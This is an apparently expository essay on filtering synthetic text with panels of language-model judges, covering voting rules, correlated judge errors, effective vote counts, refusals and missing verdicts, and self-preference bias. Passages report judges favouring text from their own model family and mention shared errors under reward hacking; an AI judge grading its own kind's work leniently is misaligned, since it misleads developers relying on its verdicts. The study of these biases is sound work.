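A majority vote keeps more good texts and fewer bad ones than a single judge does. Requiring unanimity removes far more bad text but also loses over a quarter of the good text. A developer who can easily generate more text can make up for that loss by starting with more. With about 13,300 raw texts, unanimity would yield as many good texts as the majority vote does, 6,804, but only 108 bad ones instead of 648.

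Running the judges in sequence, as Chang and colleagues did, reduces the extra judging. Under unanimity, a text that fails with one judge needs no further grading, so the 13,300 texts take about 31,000 calls instead of 40,000. A majority vote can stop once two judges agree, which reduces its calls from 30,000 to about 22,500.

All these figures assume that the judges err independently. Real judges often make the same mistakes, so the gains are smaller in practice.

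### When a majority makes things worse

A majority vote amplifies whatever most judges tend to do. This helps if each judge rejects most bad texts, but if each passes 60% of them and the judges err independently, a majority of three passes 64.8% and a majority of nine passes 73%. Dietrich and List discuss the classic result behind this, Condorcet's 18th-century jury theorem, under which larger groups become more reliable if each member is right more than half the time and their errors are independent. A judge can be right more than half the time overall and still pass most bad texts.

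With the 10,000 texts from the example and judges that pass 60% of bad ones, a single judge gives a precision of 77.8%. So does a majority of three, because it keeps 8% more good texts and 8% more bad ones. From the formula for two passes out of three, it follows that a majority improves on the precision of one judge only if

true acceptance + false acceptance < 1.5.

Pass rates of 90% for good texts and 60% for bad ones sum to exactly 1.5. If the sum is higher, a majority vote of three such judges has lower precision than a single judge. Requiring all three to pass a text still raises precision, to 88.7% at the 90% and 60% rates, as long as each judge passes good texts more often than bad ones.

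Some judges are well above this limit. In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) had each of 14 models write feedback to help school pupils fix 366 faulty Python programs. All 14 models then judged whether each piece of feedback was valid. Human experts labelled the feedback from six of the models, nearly 6,000 comments in all, and found about 7.6% of it invalid. The study aimed to estimate how good each generator was, but its judges passed or failed machine-written text one item at a time, as a filter's judges do.

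Most judges passed more than 96% of the valid comments, but they also passed more than 75% of the invalid ones. Jain and colleagues call this agreeableness bias. Gemini 2.5 Pro rejected more of the invalid comments than any other judge, but it still passed 46.5% of them, and it passed only 83.8% of the valid ones.

### Why the majority failed, and the veto

Under the majority rule, at least eight of the 14 judges had to pass a comment for it to be accepted. The panel accepted 80.8% of the invalid comments. Its estimate of the share of valid feedback from a generator was off by up to 14.8 percentage points, not much better than the 17.6 points for the worst single judge.

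Part of this error came from missing verdicts. In 9.7% of cases, the software could not match a judge's output to the comment it was about. Some judges misquoted the comment or named a field wrongly, and others invented labels such as "partially valid". Since a comment needed eight passes, every missing verdict counted as a fail. The researchers repaired most of these outputs, which cut the missing share to 3.5% and the largest error to 4.8 points.

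The repair did not address the judges' shared leniency. More than a quarter of the invalid comments got past all 14 judges. If the judges had erred independently and each had passed 80% of invalid comments, only about 4% would have got past all of them. No voting rule can catch a text that no judge rejects. Requiring all 14 judges to pass a comment would also have been impractical, because only 58% of the valid comments met that standard.

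Jain and colleagues got better results by letting a minority overrule the rest. Their best rule rejected a comment if at least four of the 14 judges called it invalid. When every judge answers, this is the same as requiring 11 passes. But missing verdicts don't count as objections under the veto, so they hardly affect the result. The veto cut the largest error to 2.8 points. This fits a result that Dietrich and List mention, that if judges lean in one direction, a score above or below the median can be more accurate than the median. How far to move from the median depends on the size of the bias, and Jain and colleagues needed human labels to find that a threshold of four worked best for their panel.

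The veto estimates the share of valid feedback with only a small error, but that doesn't make it a good filter. It passed 69.1% of the invalid comments and rejected 4.5% of the valid ones. These mistakes partly cancel out in the estimate, but in a filter each one means that a comment is wrongly kept or removed. Out of 1,000 comments like those in the study, the veto would remove about 23 invalid ones and 42 valid ones, raising precision from 92.4% to 94.4%. By the same arithmetic, Gemini 2.5 Pro alone would have reached 95.6% but discarded 16% of the valid comments.

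### Correcting the count

The same study also corrects the estimate directly. If a judge's two acceptance rates are known, its pass rate shows how much of the pool is good:

share of good texts = (pass rate − false acceptance) / (true acceptance − false acceptance).

In the 10,000-text example, a single judge passes 72% of the texts, and (0.72 − 0.30) / (0.90 − 0.30) recovers the correct 70%. The result is much less stable with a lenient judge. If the acceptance rates are 96% and 75%, a one-point change in the pass rate moves the result by almost five points.

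Jain and colleagues therefore estimated 42 unknowns together: the quality of each of the 14 generators and two acceptance rates for each of the 14 judges. They used regression to find the values that best fitted both the available human labels and the 196 pass rates, one for each pairing of a judge and a generator. Without any human labels, the regression's largest error was 15.8 points. With labels for one generator (about 1,000 comments), it matched the best voting rule, and with labels for five, its largest error fell to 1.2 points.

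The method assumes that a judge's acceptance rates stay the same from one generator to the next, which may not be true if a new generator makes subtler mistakes. A developer can use the method to check how good a batch is, but it doesn't identify the bad texts, so the developer still needs a voting rule to decide which texts to keep.

### A different rule for unsafe examples

A filter can be stricter with one kind of text than with another. *Lightweight Safety Guardrails via Synthetic Data and RL-guided Adversarial Training*, a paper from Apple, generated a million user queries, each labeled "safe" or "unsafe", to train a small model that detects unsafe requests. A panel of judges checked the labels. Each judge gave a verdict, a confidence level and any specific type of harm it had identified, and the panel adopted the majority verdict.

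The filter discards a query if the panel disagrees with its label and the panel's confidence is above a threshold. It also discards a query, whatever the panel's confidence, if the label specifies a type of harm that the judges did not identify. It keeps all other queries, including any labelled "safe" that the panel judges unsafe without enough confidence to pass the threshold. The paper also describes the filter more simply, as dropping any query whose label lacks a majority, but that rule would be stricter.

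The filter most readily removes harmless queries labelled "unsafe", which would teach the model to block too much. It can leave in some harmful queries labelled "safe", which would teach the model to miss real danger. A developer who worries more about missed danger would want to apply the confidence threshold the other way round.

### Ties, missing verdicts and refusals

A panel with an even number of judges can tie, and the rule for ties strongly affects which texts it keeps. Suppose the developer in the 10,000-text example adds a fourth judge like the other three. If a two-two tie counts as a fail, the panel keeps 94.8% of good texts with a precision of 96.4%. If it counts as a pass, the panel keeps 99.6% of good texts, but precision drops to 87.0%, slightly below that of a single judge.

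Percentage thresholds can also be misleading in small panels. *(Towards) Scalable Reliable Automated Evaluation with Large Language Models* (2026) compares texts in pairs and tries thresholds of 50%, 75%, 90% and 100% agreement, with a draw if the judges don't reach the threshold. With three judges, the top three thresholds all require a unanimous vote, since two out of three is 67%.

A missing verdict changes the effective voting rule. If one of three judges returns no usable verdict and the filter still requires two passes, both remaining judges have to pass the text. In the example, the panel would then keep only 81% of good texts, though with a precision of 95.5%. If the filter counts the missing verdict as a pass, only one of the other two judges has to pass the text, and precision falls to 81.9%. *DLawBench* leaves out a judge from the same company as the model under test and averages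 the two remaining scores. In a filter, averaging would let a score of 8 make up for a 6.

Another option is to ignore unusable votes and count the rest, but this can leave very few. *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (2026) applied several counting rules to the same groups of four votes on which of two answers was better. Under one rule, a single vote for an answer decides the result when two of the other votes are ties and the fourth is invalid. The choice of rule also affected whether changing a Qwen judge's temperature appeared to help. In a set of 40 items, the change lowered the judge's accuracy by 1.9 or 4.7 points under two of the rules and raised it by 8.0 points under another. A filter can avoid decisions by one vote by requiring a minimum number of valid verdicts and sending the text back to the judges when there are too few.

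Refusals need more care than formatting errors because they probably don't occur at random. A judge is most likely to refuse when the text is about violence or self-harm. If the filter counts refusals as fails, a safety dataset could lose the examples it was built to include. Asking the same judge again may not help, so the developer may need a different judge for such texts.

### One failing judge and the average

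Some software records a refusal or an unreadable answer as a score of 0. *ROPOLL* (Acharya, Pan and Verkhovsky, 2026) gives this as one of its main arguments against averaging. The researchers tested 13 open models and found that, on average, 0.6% of outputs on one dataset and 3.4% on another could not be read as a score. The smallest model failed on 33% of the texts in the second dataset.

Their model of a panel assumes that each judge is right on average when it works properly, but sometimes fails and returns something else. The average of *N* judges is then off by

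bias = (1/*N*) × sum over the judges of failure rate × (average failed score − true score).

From this they conclude that one judge that sometimes fails can make the bias of an average arbitrarily large, however many judges there are. In the proof, the failed score moves further from the truth as the panel grows, which cancels the effect of dividing by *N*. But the paper also defines scores as lying between 0 and a maximum *K*, so a failed score can't be more than *K* away from the truth, and the bias is at most *K* times the average failure rate. On a scale from 0 to 10 with a failure rate of 3.4%, that is at most about a third of a point. To shift the average of three judges by five points, one judge that fails 1% of the time would have to miss the true score by about 1,500 points each time it failed.

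The bias is therefore unbounded only if the software accepts impossible scores. The paper's most dramatic result depends on accepting them. On a dataset with scores from 0 to 4, the researchers replaced 40% of the scores with random values that could lie far outside that range. The typical error was 4,951 for the average and 9.2 for their own method, but a valid score for a single criterion can be wrong by at most 4 points. Rejecting scores outside the range would have prevented the problem.

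A failed score within the range can still lead to the wrong decision on a text. If two judges give a good text a 9 and the third returns a 0, the average is 6, and a filter with a cut-off of 7 discards the text. The median is still 9, so a majority vote would keep it. If each of three judges fails independently on 3.4% of texts, about one text in ten has at least one failed score.

Acharya and colleagues replace the average with the geometric median. A judge's scores on several criteria form a point, and the geometric median is the point with the smallest total distance to all the judges' points. With one score per judge, it is the ordinary median, so a majority vote on one overall score already has the same protection against outlying judges. With several criteria, the geometric median can do better than a separate median for each. A judge that gives 0 for one criterion and 5 for another,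 when both should be 2.5, doesn't look unusual on either criterion alone, but its point lies far from the others.

The researchers tested this by replacing valid scores with artificial errors. When they replaced 30% of the judges' results with random combinations of the lowest and highest scores, the geometric median reduced one panel's typical error from about 1.45 to 1.18. When the failed scores were all zeros, or the reverse of the true score, the methods differed little. The geometric median was up to 6.4% less accurate than the average when no errors were added, and slightly worse when the errors were small and random around the true score. With three judges, the geometric median can withstand one failure on a text but not two.

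## Why several judges can amount to about two votes

In the 10,000-text example, a majority vote raised precision from 87.5% to 91.3%, but only because the three judges made their errors independently. Real judges tend to pass the same bad texts. Where researchers have measured this overlap in errors, even large panels provide only about as much information as two or three independent judges.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

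Condorcet showed in 1785 that a majority vote between two answers approaches 100% accuracy as more voters join, if each voter is right more than half the time and errs independently. If each voter is right 68% of the time, a majority vote among three is right 76% of the time, among nine 87%, and among 51 more than 99%.

Independence is the hard condition to meet. Judges' errors can be correlated even if the judges never see each other's verdicts, because some bad texts are harder to catch than others. Suppose three judges each pass 30% of bad texts. If they err independently, a majority vote passes 21.6%. Now suppose half of the bad texts contain an obvious mistake that every judge catches, and the other half contain a subtle one that each judge independently misses 60% of the time. Each judge still passes 30% of bad texts, but the majority vote passes none of the obvious half and 64.8% of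 the subtle half. That is 32.4% of all bad texts, slightly worse than a single judge.

### The effective number of votes

Each judge's error record has a 1 for every text it gets wrong and a 0 for every text it gets right. The correlation between two judges' records, φ, measures how much their errors overlap. It is 0 if their errors are unrelated and 1 if they err on exactly the same texts. In the example with obvious and subtle mistakes, φ is about 0.43.

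Suppose *k* judges have error records with the same variance *v*, and *φ* is the mean correlation between pairs. The average of their records then has the variance

(1/*k*²) × [*k* × *v* + *k*(*k* − 1) × *φ* × *v*] = (*v*/*k*) × [1 + (*k* − 1)*φ*].

For *n* independent judges, the variance would be *v*/*n*. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of votes:

*n* = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*φ*).

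The formula comes from the statistician Leslie Kish, who used it for surveys. With *φ* = 0.39, three judges count as 3/1.78, or about 1.7 votes, and nine count as 9/4.12, or about 2.2. If more judges are added with the same overlap, *n* approaches but never exceeds 1/*φ*, which is about 2.6 here.

The effective number measures how noisy the average vote is, not how accurate the majority is. The three judges in the example amount to 1.6 votes, yet their majority was no more accurate than one of them alone. The 21 judge configurations in *SynthAVE* (2026) amounted to only 2.6 votes, but together they beat every individual judge.

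How much overlapping errors hurt a filter depends on the voting rule. The table uses the same 10,000 texts as before, 7,000 of them good, and judges that each pass 90% of good texts and 30% of bad ones. The correlated figures come from a beta-binomial model, which gives each text its own chance of misleading a judge, and assume the same φ for good and bad texts.

| Rule for three judges | Errors | Good texts kept | Bad texts kept | Precision |
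|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least two passes | Independent | 6,804 | 648 | 91.3% |
| At least two passes | φ = 0.39 | 6,435 | 833 | 88.5% |
| All three pass | Independent | 5,103 | 81 | 98.4% |
| All three pass | φ = 0.39 | 5,656 | 357 | 94.1% |

When the judges' errors are correlated, the majority's precision is only one point higher than a single judge's. Requiring unanimity still helps, but it lets in more than four times as many bad texts as it would if the errors were independent. It also keeps more good texts than it would with independent errors, because the judges often wrongly reject the same ones.

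### Nine judges from seven families

The value of 0.39 comes from a May 2026 study by Kohli, a researcher at Apple. The judges were GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Llama 4 Maverick, Llama 4 Scout, Qwen3-32B, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek-V3. On MNLI and SNLI, each judge read two sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. On AlphaNLI, each judge chose between two hypotheses. Kohli used 1,000 items from each of these three datasets. A hundred people had labelled each item, and their most common label counted as correct. A fourth test used 1,000 items from RewardBench, where the judge picks the better of two AI responses.

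Kohli then used a simulation to estimate how accurate the panel would have been if the judges' errors had been independent. The simulation kept each judge's pattern of mistakes, with separate error rates for items with higher and lower human agreement.

| | MNLI | SNLI | AlphaNLI | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean φ | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.33 | 0.44 |
| Effective votes | 2.2 | 2.4 | 2.5 | 2.0 |
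| Accuracy predicted for independent judges | 94.0% | 91.7% | 96.3% | 99.5% |
| Actual accuracy of the panel | 72.0% | 77.7% | 88.7% | 92.7% |
| Best single judge | 71.8% | 84.2% | 91.2% | 95.5% |

On the three inference datasets, the panel was 8 to 22 points less accurate than predicted for independent judges. On MNLI, all nine judges were wrong on 51 items, while fewer than one such item would be expected from independent judges. The judges agreed unanimously on 319 items, and 29 of those verdicts (9.1%) were wrong, compared with about 0.02% expected under independence. Requiring unanimity therefore protects a developer much less than it would if the judges were independent.

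The panel essentially tied with the best single judge on MNLI and lost to the best one on every other benchmark. That comparison is a little unfair to the panel, because Kohli used the correct labels to find the best judge, and a developer without labels wouldn't know which to pick. Qwen3-32B was best on MNLI, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 was best on SNLI and RewardBench. On MNLI, the panel scored 4.5 points above the nine judges' average of 67.5%, so voting did protect against choosing a poor judge.

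Rewording the prompt, reversing the order of the labels or raising the temperature barely changed the overlap, leaving the MNLI panel at 2.15 to 2.18 effective votes. Asking the judges to reason step by step before answering (chain-of-thought) raised φ to 0.46, which lowered the effective number of votes to 1.9, and the panel's accuracy dropped to 69.2%. Kohli attributes this to the judges sharing their reasoning errors too.

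Smarter ways of combining the votes also helped little. Kohli tried weighting judges by their accuracy and by Dawid–Skene, which estimates each judge's error rates from the votes alone. These methods closed at most 11% of the gap to the performance predicted for independent judges. A third method, which gave less weight to judges with overlapping errors, closed 21% of the gap on RewardBench but did worse than a plain majority on AlphaNLI.

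### Contested labels and other limits

Some of these shared errors may be reasonable answers. Kohli drew a third of the items from those that people disagreed on most, and 36 of the 51 items that every judge missed came from that third. On average, 35% of the human annotators chose the panel's wrong answer. But contested labels can't explain the whole overlap. On the 179 MNLI items where at least 80% of people agreed, the panel was still worth only 2.7 votes, and the figure was lowest on RewardBench, whose answers are fixed.

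Kohli attributes only about 7% of the MNLI gap to some items being harder than others. That estimate measures difficulty by how much people disagreed, so it misses items that are easy for people but hard for models. The remaining gap could still come largely from items that mislead most models, as the subtle mistakes did in the earlier example. A developer loses precision whatever the cause, but if such items are responsible, choosing judges from different companies may not be enough, and the judges may also need better information.

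Kohli also estimates that ten human votes per item would be worth 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes, about twice as many as the models'. This comparison favours people, because the same annotators' majority vote defined the correct answer.

In all four tasks, the judges choose between fixed answers, whereas a filter may have to grade a long text against several criteria. The panel is also dated, since it includes GPT-4o, which was released in 2024. Kohli's φ covers every kind of error, but a filter's precision depends especially on how often the judges wrongly accept the same bad texts.

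Zhou and Lin (2026) measured that overlap directly in *JuryProbe*. They took true claims from FEVER, a fact-checking dataset, and created 300 false claims by changing a number and 300 more by changing a name. Three small open models judged the claims without any reference. Among the false claims, the mean φ was 0.40 for changed numbers and 0.37 for changed names, so the three judges were worth about 1.7 votes. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) found a lower average of 0.25 in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, where pairs drawn from 15 open models judged fixed claims. At that level, nine judges would be worth three votes, so the total is not always about two.

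### Newer judges and shared wrong answers

Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, found the same kind of overlap among newer models. They tested GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash on nine sets of texts that people had graded. They compared these judges with Jev, a model that returns only probabilities for a fixed list of answers, and expected Jev's different design to produce different mistakes.

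Adding judges mostly doesn't correct a judge's confident errors, because the others tend to make the same ones. In one test, three other judges rated the items on which the model Jev had made its 12 most confident errors in each of seven sets with graded scales. Of their 252 verdicts, 242 (96%) repeated Jev's wrong answer, whereas the judges' general habits would have produced about 50%. For Perplexity's Decider, a second model of the same type, the rate was 86.5% against an expected 47.9%. Taking the median of several judges' verdicts never gave a statistically clear improvement over the most accurate judge. More expensive models from the same three companies also repeated most of the errors.

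Here too, some of the errors are open to dispute. Where several people had graded each item, 62 of Jev's 72 confident errors were on items the graders had disagreed about. Rao and Callison-Burch also suspect that the human graders followed conventions missing from the judges' rubrics. If so, a clearer rubric might remove some of the shared errors, which adding more judges cannot do.

The broadest evidence comes from models answering questions rather than judging texts. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions from HELM, a public leaderboard. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked at random among the three wrong options. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models and up to ten options per question, the corresponding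 figures were 42% and 13%. Random picking is a low baseline, since some wrong answers are more tempting than others and people might converge on them too.

That paper's more worrying finding is that more accurate models had more errors in common, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures. A developer who replaces three weak judges with three strong ones should get fewer errors, but the remaining errors may overlap more.

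When models share misconceptions, a majority vote can be much less accurate than the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of questions correctly, while the best model alone answered 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but voting did not reliably identify the correct answer. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time.

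### Larger panels and repeated votes

Asking one model several times gives even less independent information than asking several models once. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, built juries by sampling the same judge repeatedly. On LLMBar, a set of 419 deliberately difficult comparisons, the error correlation was 0.94 to 0.97 for Qwen3 judges and 0.66 to 0.71 for MiniMax judges. Five votes from one Qwen3 model were therefore equivalent to little more than one independent vote, and five from a MiniMax model to about 1.3 or 1.4.

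Yang and colleagues found that predictions assuming independent votes missed the juries' accuracy by a median of about 8 points on LLMBar and 9 on a second dataset. A beta-binomial model that included the correlation between votes missed by less than 1 point on both. Juries of different models also fell short of what independence predicted. To illustrate how little voting adds, the paper uses the smallest Qwen3 model, whose accuracy rose from 46.3% with one vote to 48.2% with five. This is a poor example because, when a judge is right less than half the time, a majority of independent votes should be less accurate than a single vote.

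The next table compares the measurements, converted to panels of three judges. The studies define errors somewhat differently. Acharya and colleagues, for instance, counted a judge as right if its scores fell within a set distance of the reference scores.

| Study | Judges | φ | Value of three judges, in votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gorbett and colleagues | Pairs of open models, false claims only | 0.25 | 2.0 |
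| Kohli | Nine models, inference datasets | 0.33–0.39 | 1.7–1.8 |
| Zhou and Lin | Three small models, false claims only | 0.37–0.40 | 1.7 |
| Acharya and colleagues | 13 open models, scores on several criteria | 0.45–0.53 | 1.5–1.6 |
| Yang and colleagues | One model sampled repeatedly | 0.66–0.97 | 1.0–1.3 |

Most of a panel's benefit therefore comes from its first few judges. Kohli's panels averaged 1.7 effective votes with three judges, 2.0 with five and 2.2 with nine. Acharya and colleagues tested panels of one to four judges and found that the typical error fell sharply as panels grew to three judges, then levelled off.

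Vaugrante and Hagendorff also found little gain beyond three judges, but they measured average bias, not how often judges misjudge the same sentence. Averaging three judges built on different models reduced the average bias by 37% for sentiment ratings and 35% for toxicity ratings, compared with a single judge. This is close to the reduction of about 42% expected if the judges' biases were independent and centred on zero. Because a lenient judge can offset a strict one, a panel's average score can be well balanced even when its judges pass the same bad texts.

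Even three judges may not be worth the extra computation if one of them is clearly the best. *SLMJury* (2026), a study of small models that marked answers as right or wrong, tested all ten three-judge panels drawn from its five best judges. The best panel was right 89.61% of the time, while the best single judge was right 89.55% of the time and used a third of the computation.

### What agreement between two judges proves

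Developers sometimes check a judge by comparing it with another model. *From Procedures to Permissions* (2026) describes a filter for synthetic records of AI agents at work. The judge, GLM-5.2, passed 2,871 of 4,413 records, and these became training data. As a check, GPT-6 Sol judged a random 100 of the unfiltered records, using the same inputs and criteria. The two models agreed on 91%, which the paper presents as support for using model judges as a practical filter.

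This agreement is well above chance. If GPT-6 Sol passed roughly 65% of records, as GLM-5.2 did overall, the two would have agreed on 55% by chance, and Cohen's kappa would be about 0.80. But no human had labelled the records, so the result can't show how often the judges were right.

With a pass-or-fail verdict, exactly one of the two judges is right whenever they disagree. The nine disagreements therefore mean that the judges' average accuracy on the sample was at most 95.5%. On the other 91 records, both were right or both were wrong, and the agreement rate doesn't reveal which. Suppose the two judges err equally often. The same 91% then fits very different filters:

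| Correlation between errors | Accuracy of each judge | Records both judge wrongly, per 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95% | 0.2 |
| 0.39 | 92% | 3.5 |
| 0.72 | 80% | 15.5 |

The comparison shows that replacing GLM-5.2 with GPT-6 Sol would have changed few decisions. To learn whether those decisions were correct, the developers would have needed people to grade a sample, including records on which the models agreed. More model scores would not have settled this. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) points out that an error common to all judges cannot be detected from their disagreement. If every judge scores a text two points too high, the differences between their scores stay the same.

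After adjusting for the models' tendency to say yes, Gorbett and colleagues found that up to 37% of the claims that both models in a pair accepted were false. They also offer a partial check that needs no human labels. Each model separately judges a claim and its opposite, such as "61 is below 72" and "61 is above 72". If two models accept both statements, they must share at least one error. The check misses cases where both models consistently accept the false statement and reject the true one.

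### Lowering the correlation

Choosing judges from different companies, the usual advice, seems to help only a little. In Kohli's panel, φ averaged about 0.44 for pairs from the same company and 0.39 for other pairs, and the three most correlated pairs were all from different companies. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest value, 0.60. When Kohli kept only the best judge from each of the seven families, the panel was worth 1.9 votes, less than the full panel of nine judges.

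A lower correlation also doesn't guarantee fewer shared errors. If two judges pass bad texts at rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, the share that both pass is

*p*₁*p*₂ + *φ* × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) × *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)).

Two judges that each pass 30% of bad texts will both pass 9% of them if their errors are uncorrelated (φ = 0), and 17% if φ is 0.39. But if a developer swaps in a less correlated judge with a higher error rate, the higher error rate can let through as many bad texts as the lower correlation stops. Gorbett and colleagues saw this with probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity instead of its written answer. With one kind of probe, pairing different families lowered φ from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both probes accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another kind, φ also fell, but the share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

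Giving the judges better evidence had a much larger effect. Without references, a majority of Zhou and Lin's three judges accepted 43% of the claims with changed numbers and 12% of those with changed names. Given a trusted reference for every claim, the same judges accepted none of the false claims and all of the true ones. This was an easy test, because each false claim differed from its reference by a single detail. In another test, with published abstracts as references, the number of false scientific claims that all three judges accepted fell from ten to zero out of 190. Their errors still overlapped somewhat (φ = 0.11).

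The references have to be good, though. Zhou and Lin also used a basic search tool, which often failed to find the relevant sentence, to recheck only the scientific claims that the majority had accepted. False acceptances fell from 21% to about 2%, but true acceptances fell from 60% to around 30%, so the filter would have discarded about half of the good text it had kept. References can also distract judges from other faults. On claims that contradicted themselves, judges with references accepted 14% of the false ones, compared with 1% for the majority without references.

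A check that doesn't use a language model might help more than another judge. A program can run synthetic code against tests or recalculate a sum, and it should fail for different reasons than a model does. Suppose a developer combines two judges whose errors have a correlation of 0.39 with one check that errs equally often but whose errors are uncorrelated with theirs. The mean φ falls to 0.13, and the three votes are worth 2.4 independent votes, more than those of Kohli's nine models. Human votes could serve the same purpose where no program can check the text. Both ideas rest only on the formula, since none of these studies measured how much the errors of programs or people overlap with those of model judges, and Kohli leaves mixed panels of people and models as an open question.

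## When a judge grades text from its own model family

A judge's error rates can depend on which model wrote the text. Developers often generate and filter text with models from the same company, and if the judge is more lenient with text from its own family, more bad text gets through. In *pdfQA*, Schimanski, Kolli and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4.1 write questions and answers about long documents and used the smaller GPT-4.1-mini to check them. This quality filter removed 20.4% of the synthetic questions and 58% of the questions people had written for older datasets.

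This happened mainly because many of the human-written questions asked about "this table", which makes no sense to someone who has the whole document, and the filter was meant to remove such questions, rather than because of favouritism. After a further filter had removed the easy questions, people checked samples of the rest and found 88% of the synthetic questions and 91% of the human-written ones correct. Self-preference means that a judge grades its own or a related model's text more favourably than the quality warrants, so detecting it requires an independent measure of quality as well as pass rates.

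### Separating bias from good judgment

Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, define self-preference as a model rating its own text above other texts that human annotators consider equally good. On tasks with checkable answers, an answer key or a program can replace the annotators.

*Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) took this approach with maths problems, multiple-choice questions and coding tasks. Eleven open models compared their own answers with those of seven other models. The models that solved more problems were also more accurate judges, and they chose their own answers more often, mostly with good reason. On the maths problems where only one of the two answers was correct, Qwen2.5-72B was right 96.6% of the time when it picked its own answer. But when its own answer was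 wrong, it still picked that answer 86% of the time.

Even that 86% isn't all self-preference, because a model that can't solve a problem may also miss another model's mistake on it. In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) tested this by replacing the judge's own wrong answer with a different model's wrong answer to the same question. When they re-ran four earlier studies this way, only 10.4% of the apparent self-preference remained.

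The remainder was larger for some of the bigger models. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, Qwen2.5-72B gave its own wrong answers an average 62% probability of being the better answer, compared with 43% for other models' wrong answers. Llama 3.2 3B favoured its own wrong answers 13 points less than other models'.

The other 90% still matters for a filter, because a bad text does the same damage whatever the reason it passed. But that 90% is ordinary judging error, and a judge from another family may make the same mistakes.

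Without an answer key, researchers can compare several judges on the same text:

family effect = support from the related judge − average support from the other judges.

*Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) compared how judges from four families of open models scored head-to-head contests between answers from their own and other families. The Yi judge gave Yi's answers 49.7% of the available points, close to an even split, but the other three judges gave the same answers only 42.1%. Across the four families, judges favored their own family's answers by 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points. Controlling for answer quality with human verdicts did not shrink this effect.

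Simply comparing a judge's support for its own family with its support for the others would have been misleading, because the result had a correlation of 0.95 with the quality of each family's answers. That made Qwen look heavily biased and Yi almost fair.

The effect doesn't appear in every family. *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found in a similar comparison that Gemma and Llama judges favoured their own families by 3.8 and 2.6 points, while a Qwen judge was 2.8 points harsher on its own.

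### Measurements on newer models

In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on 620 questions from practising physicians. Eight models answered every question, and each model then scored and ranked all eight answers with the authorship hidden. The table compares how each judge rated its own answers with how the other seven judges rated them.

| Judge | Places higher in the ranking of eight | Difference in score, 0–5 scale |
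|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2.94 | +0.32 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 2.22 | −0.75 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 1.24 | +0.67 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.97 | +0.02 |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 0.73 | +0.64 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.68 | +0.55 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.65 | −0.09 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 0.32 | 0.00 |

All eight judges ranked their own answers higher than the other judges did, by 1.22 places on average. The true figure is probably a little lower, because each of the other judges also moves its own answer up, which pushes the remaining seven down. If all judges do this equally, the shift relative to a neutral judge is 1.07 places. Ansari and colleagues also had no completed physician grades to compare with, so a judge may sometimes have been right to rank its own answer higher than the others did.

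GPT-5.6 Terra ranked its own answers 2.22 places higher than the other judges did but gave them lower scores, probably because it scores strictly in general. If all judges had the same cut-off score, that strictness would keep Terra from passing too many of its own model's texts. But if the developer lowers Terra's cut-off to compensate, Terra's preference for its own answers can affect which texts pass.

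Hiding the author's name does little to reduce this bias. When Ansari and colleagues revealed the names on 200 of the questions, the average bias fell from 1.24 places to 1.15, so the judges must respond mostly to something in the text. Developers still have reason to hide the names, since *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) reports that authorship labels can bias a judge in either direction.

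*Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) reports the test closest to filtering. Twelve judges decided whether outputs met individual requirements, such as passing a particular software test, and a program determined the correct verdicts. The researchers divided each judge's false acceptance rate on its own outputs by its false acceptance rate on outputs from other families. On coding tasks, the ratio was 20 for GPT-5, 1.8 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.8 for Qwen3 235B. On a test of following instructions, most ratios were between 1 and 1.5, and only two were clearly above 1.

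GPT-5's ratio of 20 overstates its self-preference, because its faulty code is harder for other judges to catch. A majority of five judges from five families wrongly passed GPT-5's code 4.2 times as often as code from other families. When Pombal and colleagues compared only outputs of similar difficulty, GPT-5's ratio fell to between 7 and 15. That is still large, but GPT-5 was right on 97% of all verdicts, so the error rate in the ratio's denominator was probably very low.

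### Recognition, familiarity and similarity

One explanation is that judges recognise their own writing. Panickssery and colleagues found that the better a model was at identifying its own text, the more it preferred that text. To test whether recognition causes the preference, they also fine-tuned models to recognise their own text almost perfectly. Pombal and colleagues asked nine open models whether they had written each output. On coding tasks, when judges recognised their own outputs, they falsely accepted them at 1.88 times the rate for other families' outputs. When they didn't recognise them, the ratio was 0.72. A judge may also claim a text as its own because the text looks right to it, so the difference doesn't prove that recognition comes first.

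The early evidence on news summaries now looks weaker. When Roytburg and colleagues repeated that experiment with their control, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 were 18 to 23 points less likely to choose an inferior summary when it was their own than when it was another model's. However, the labels for which summaries were inferior came from GPT-5, which belongs to the same model family as both judges.

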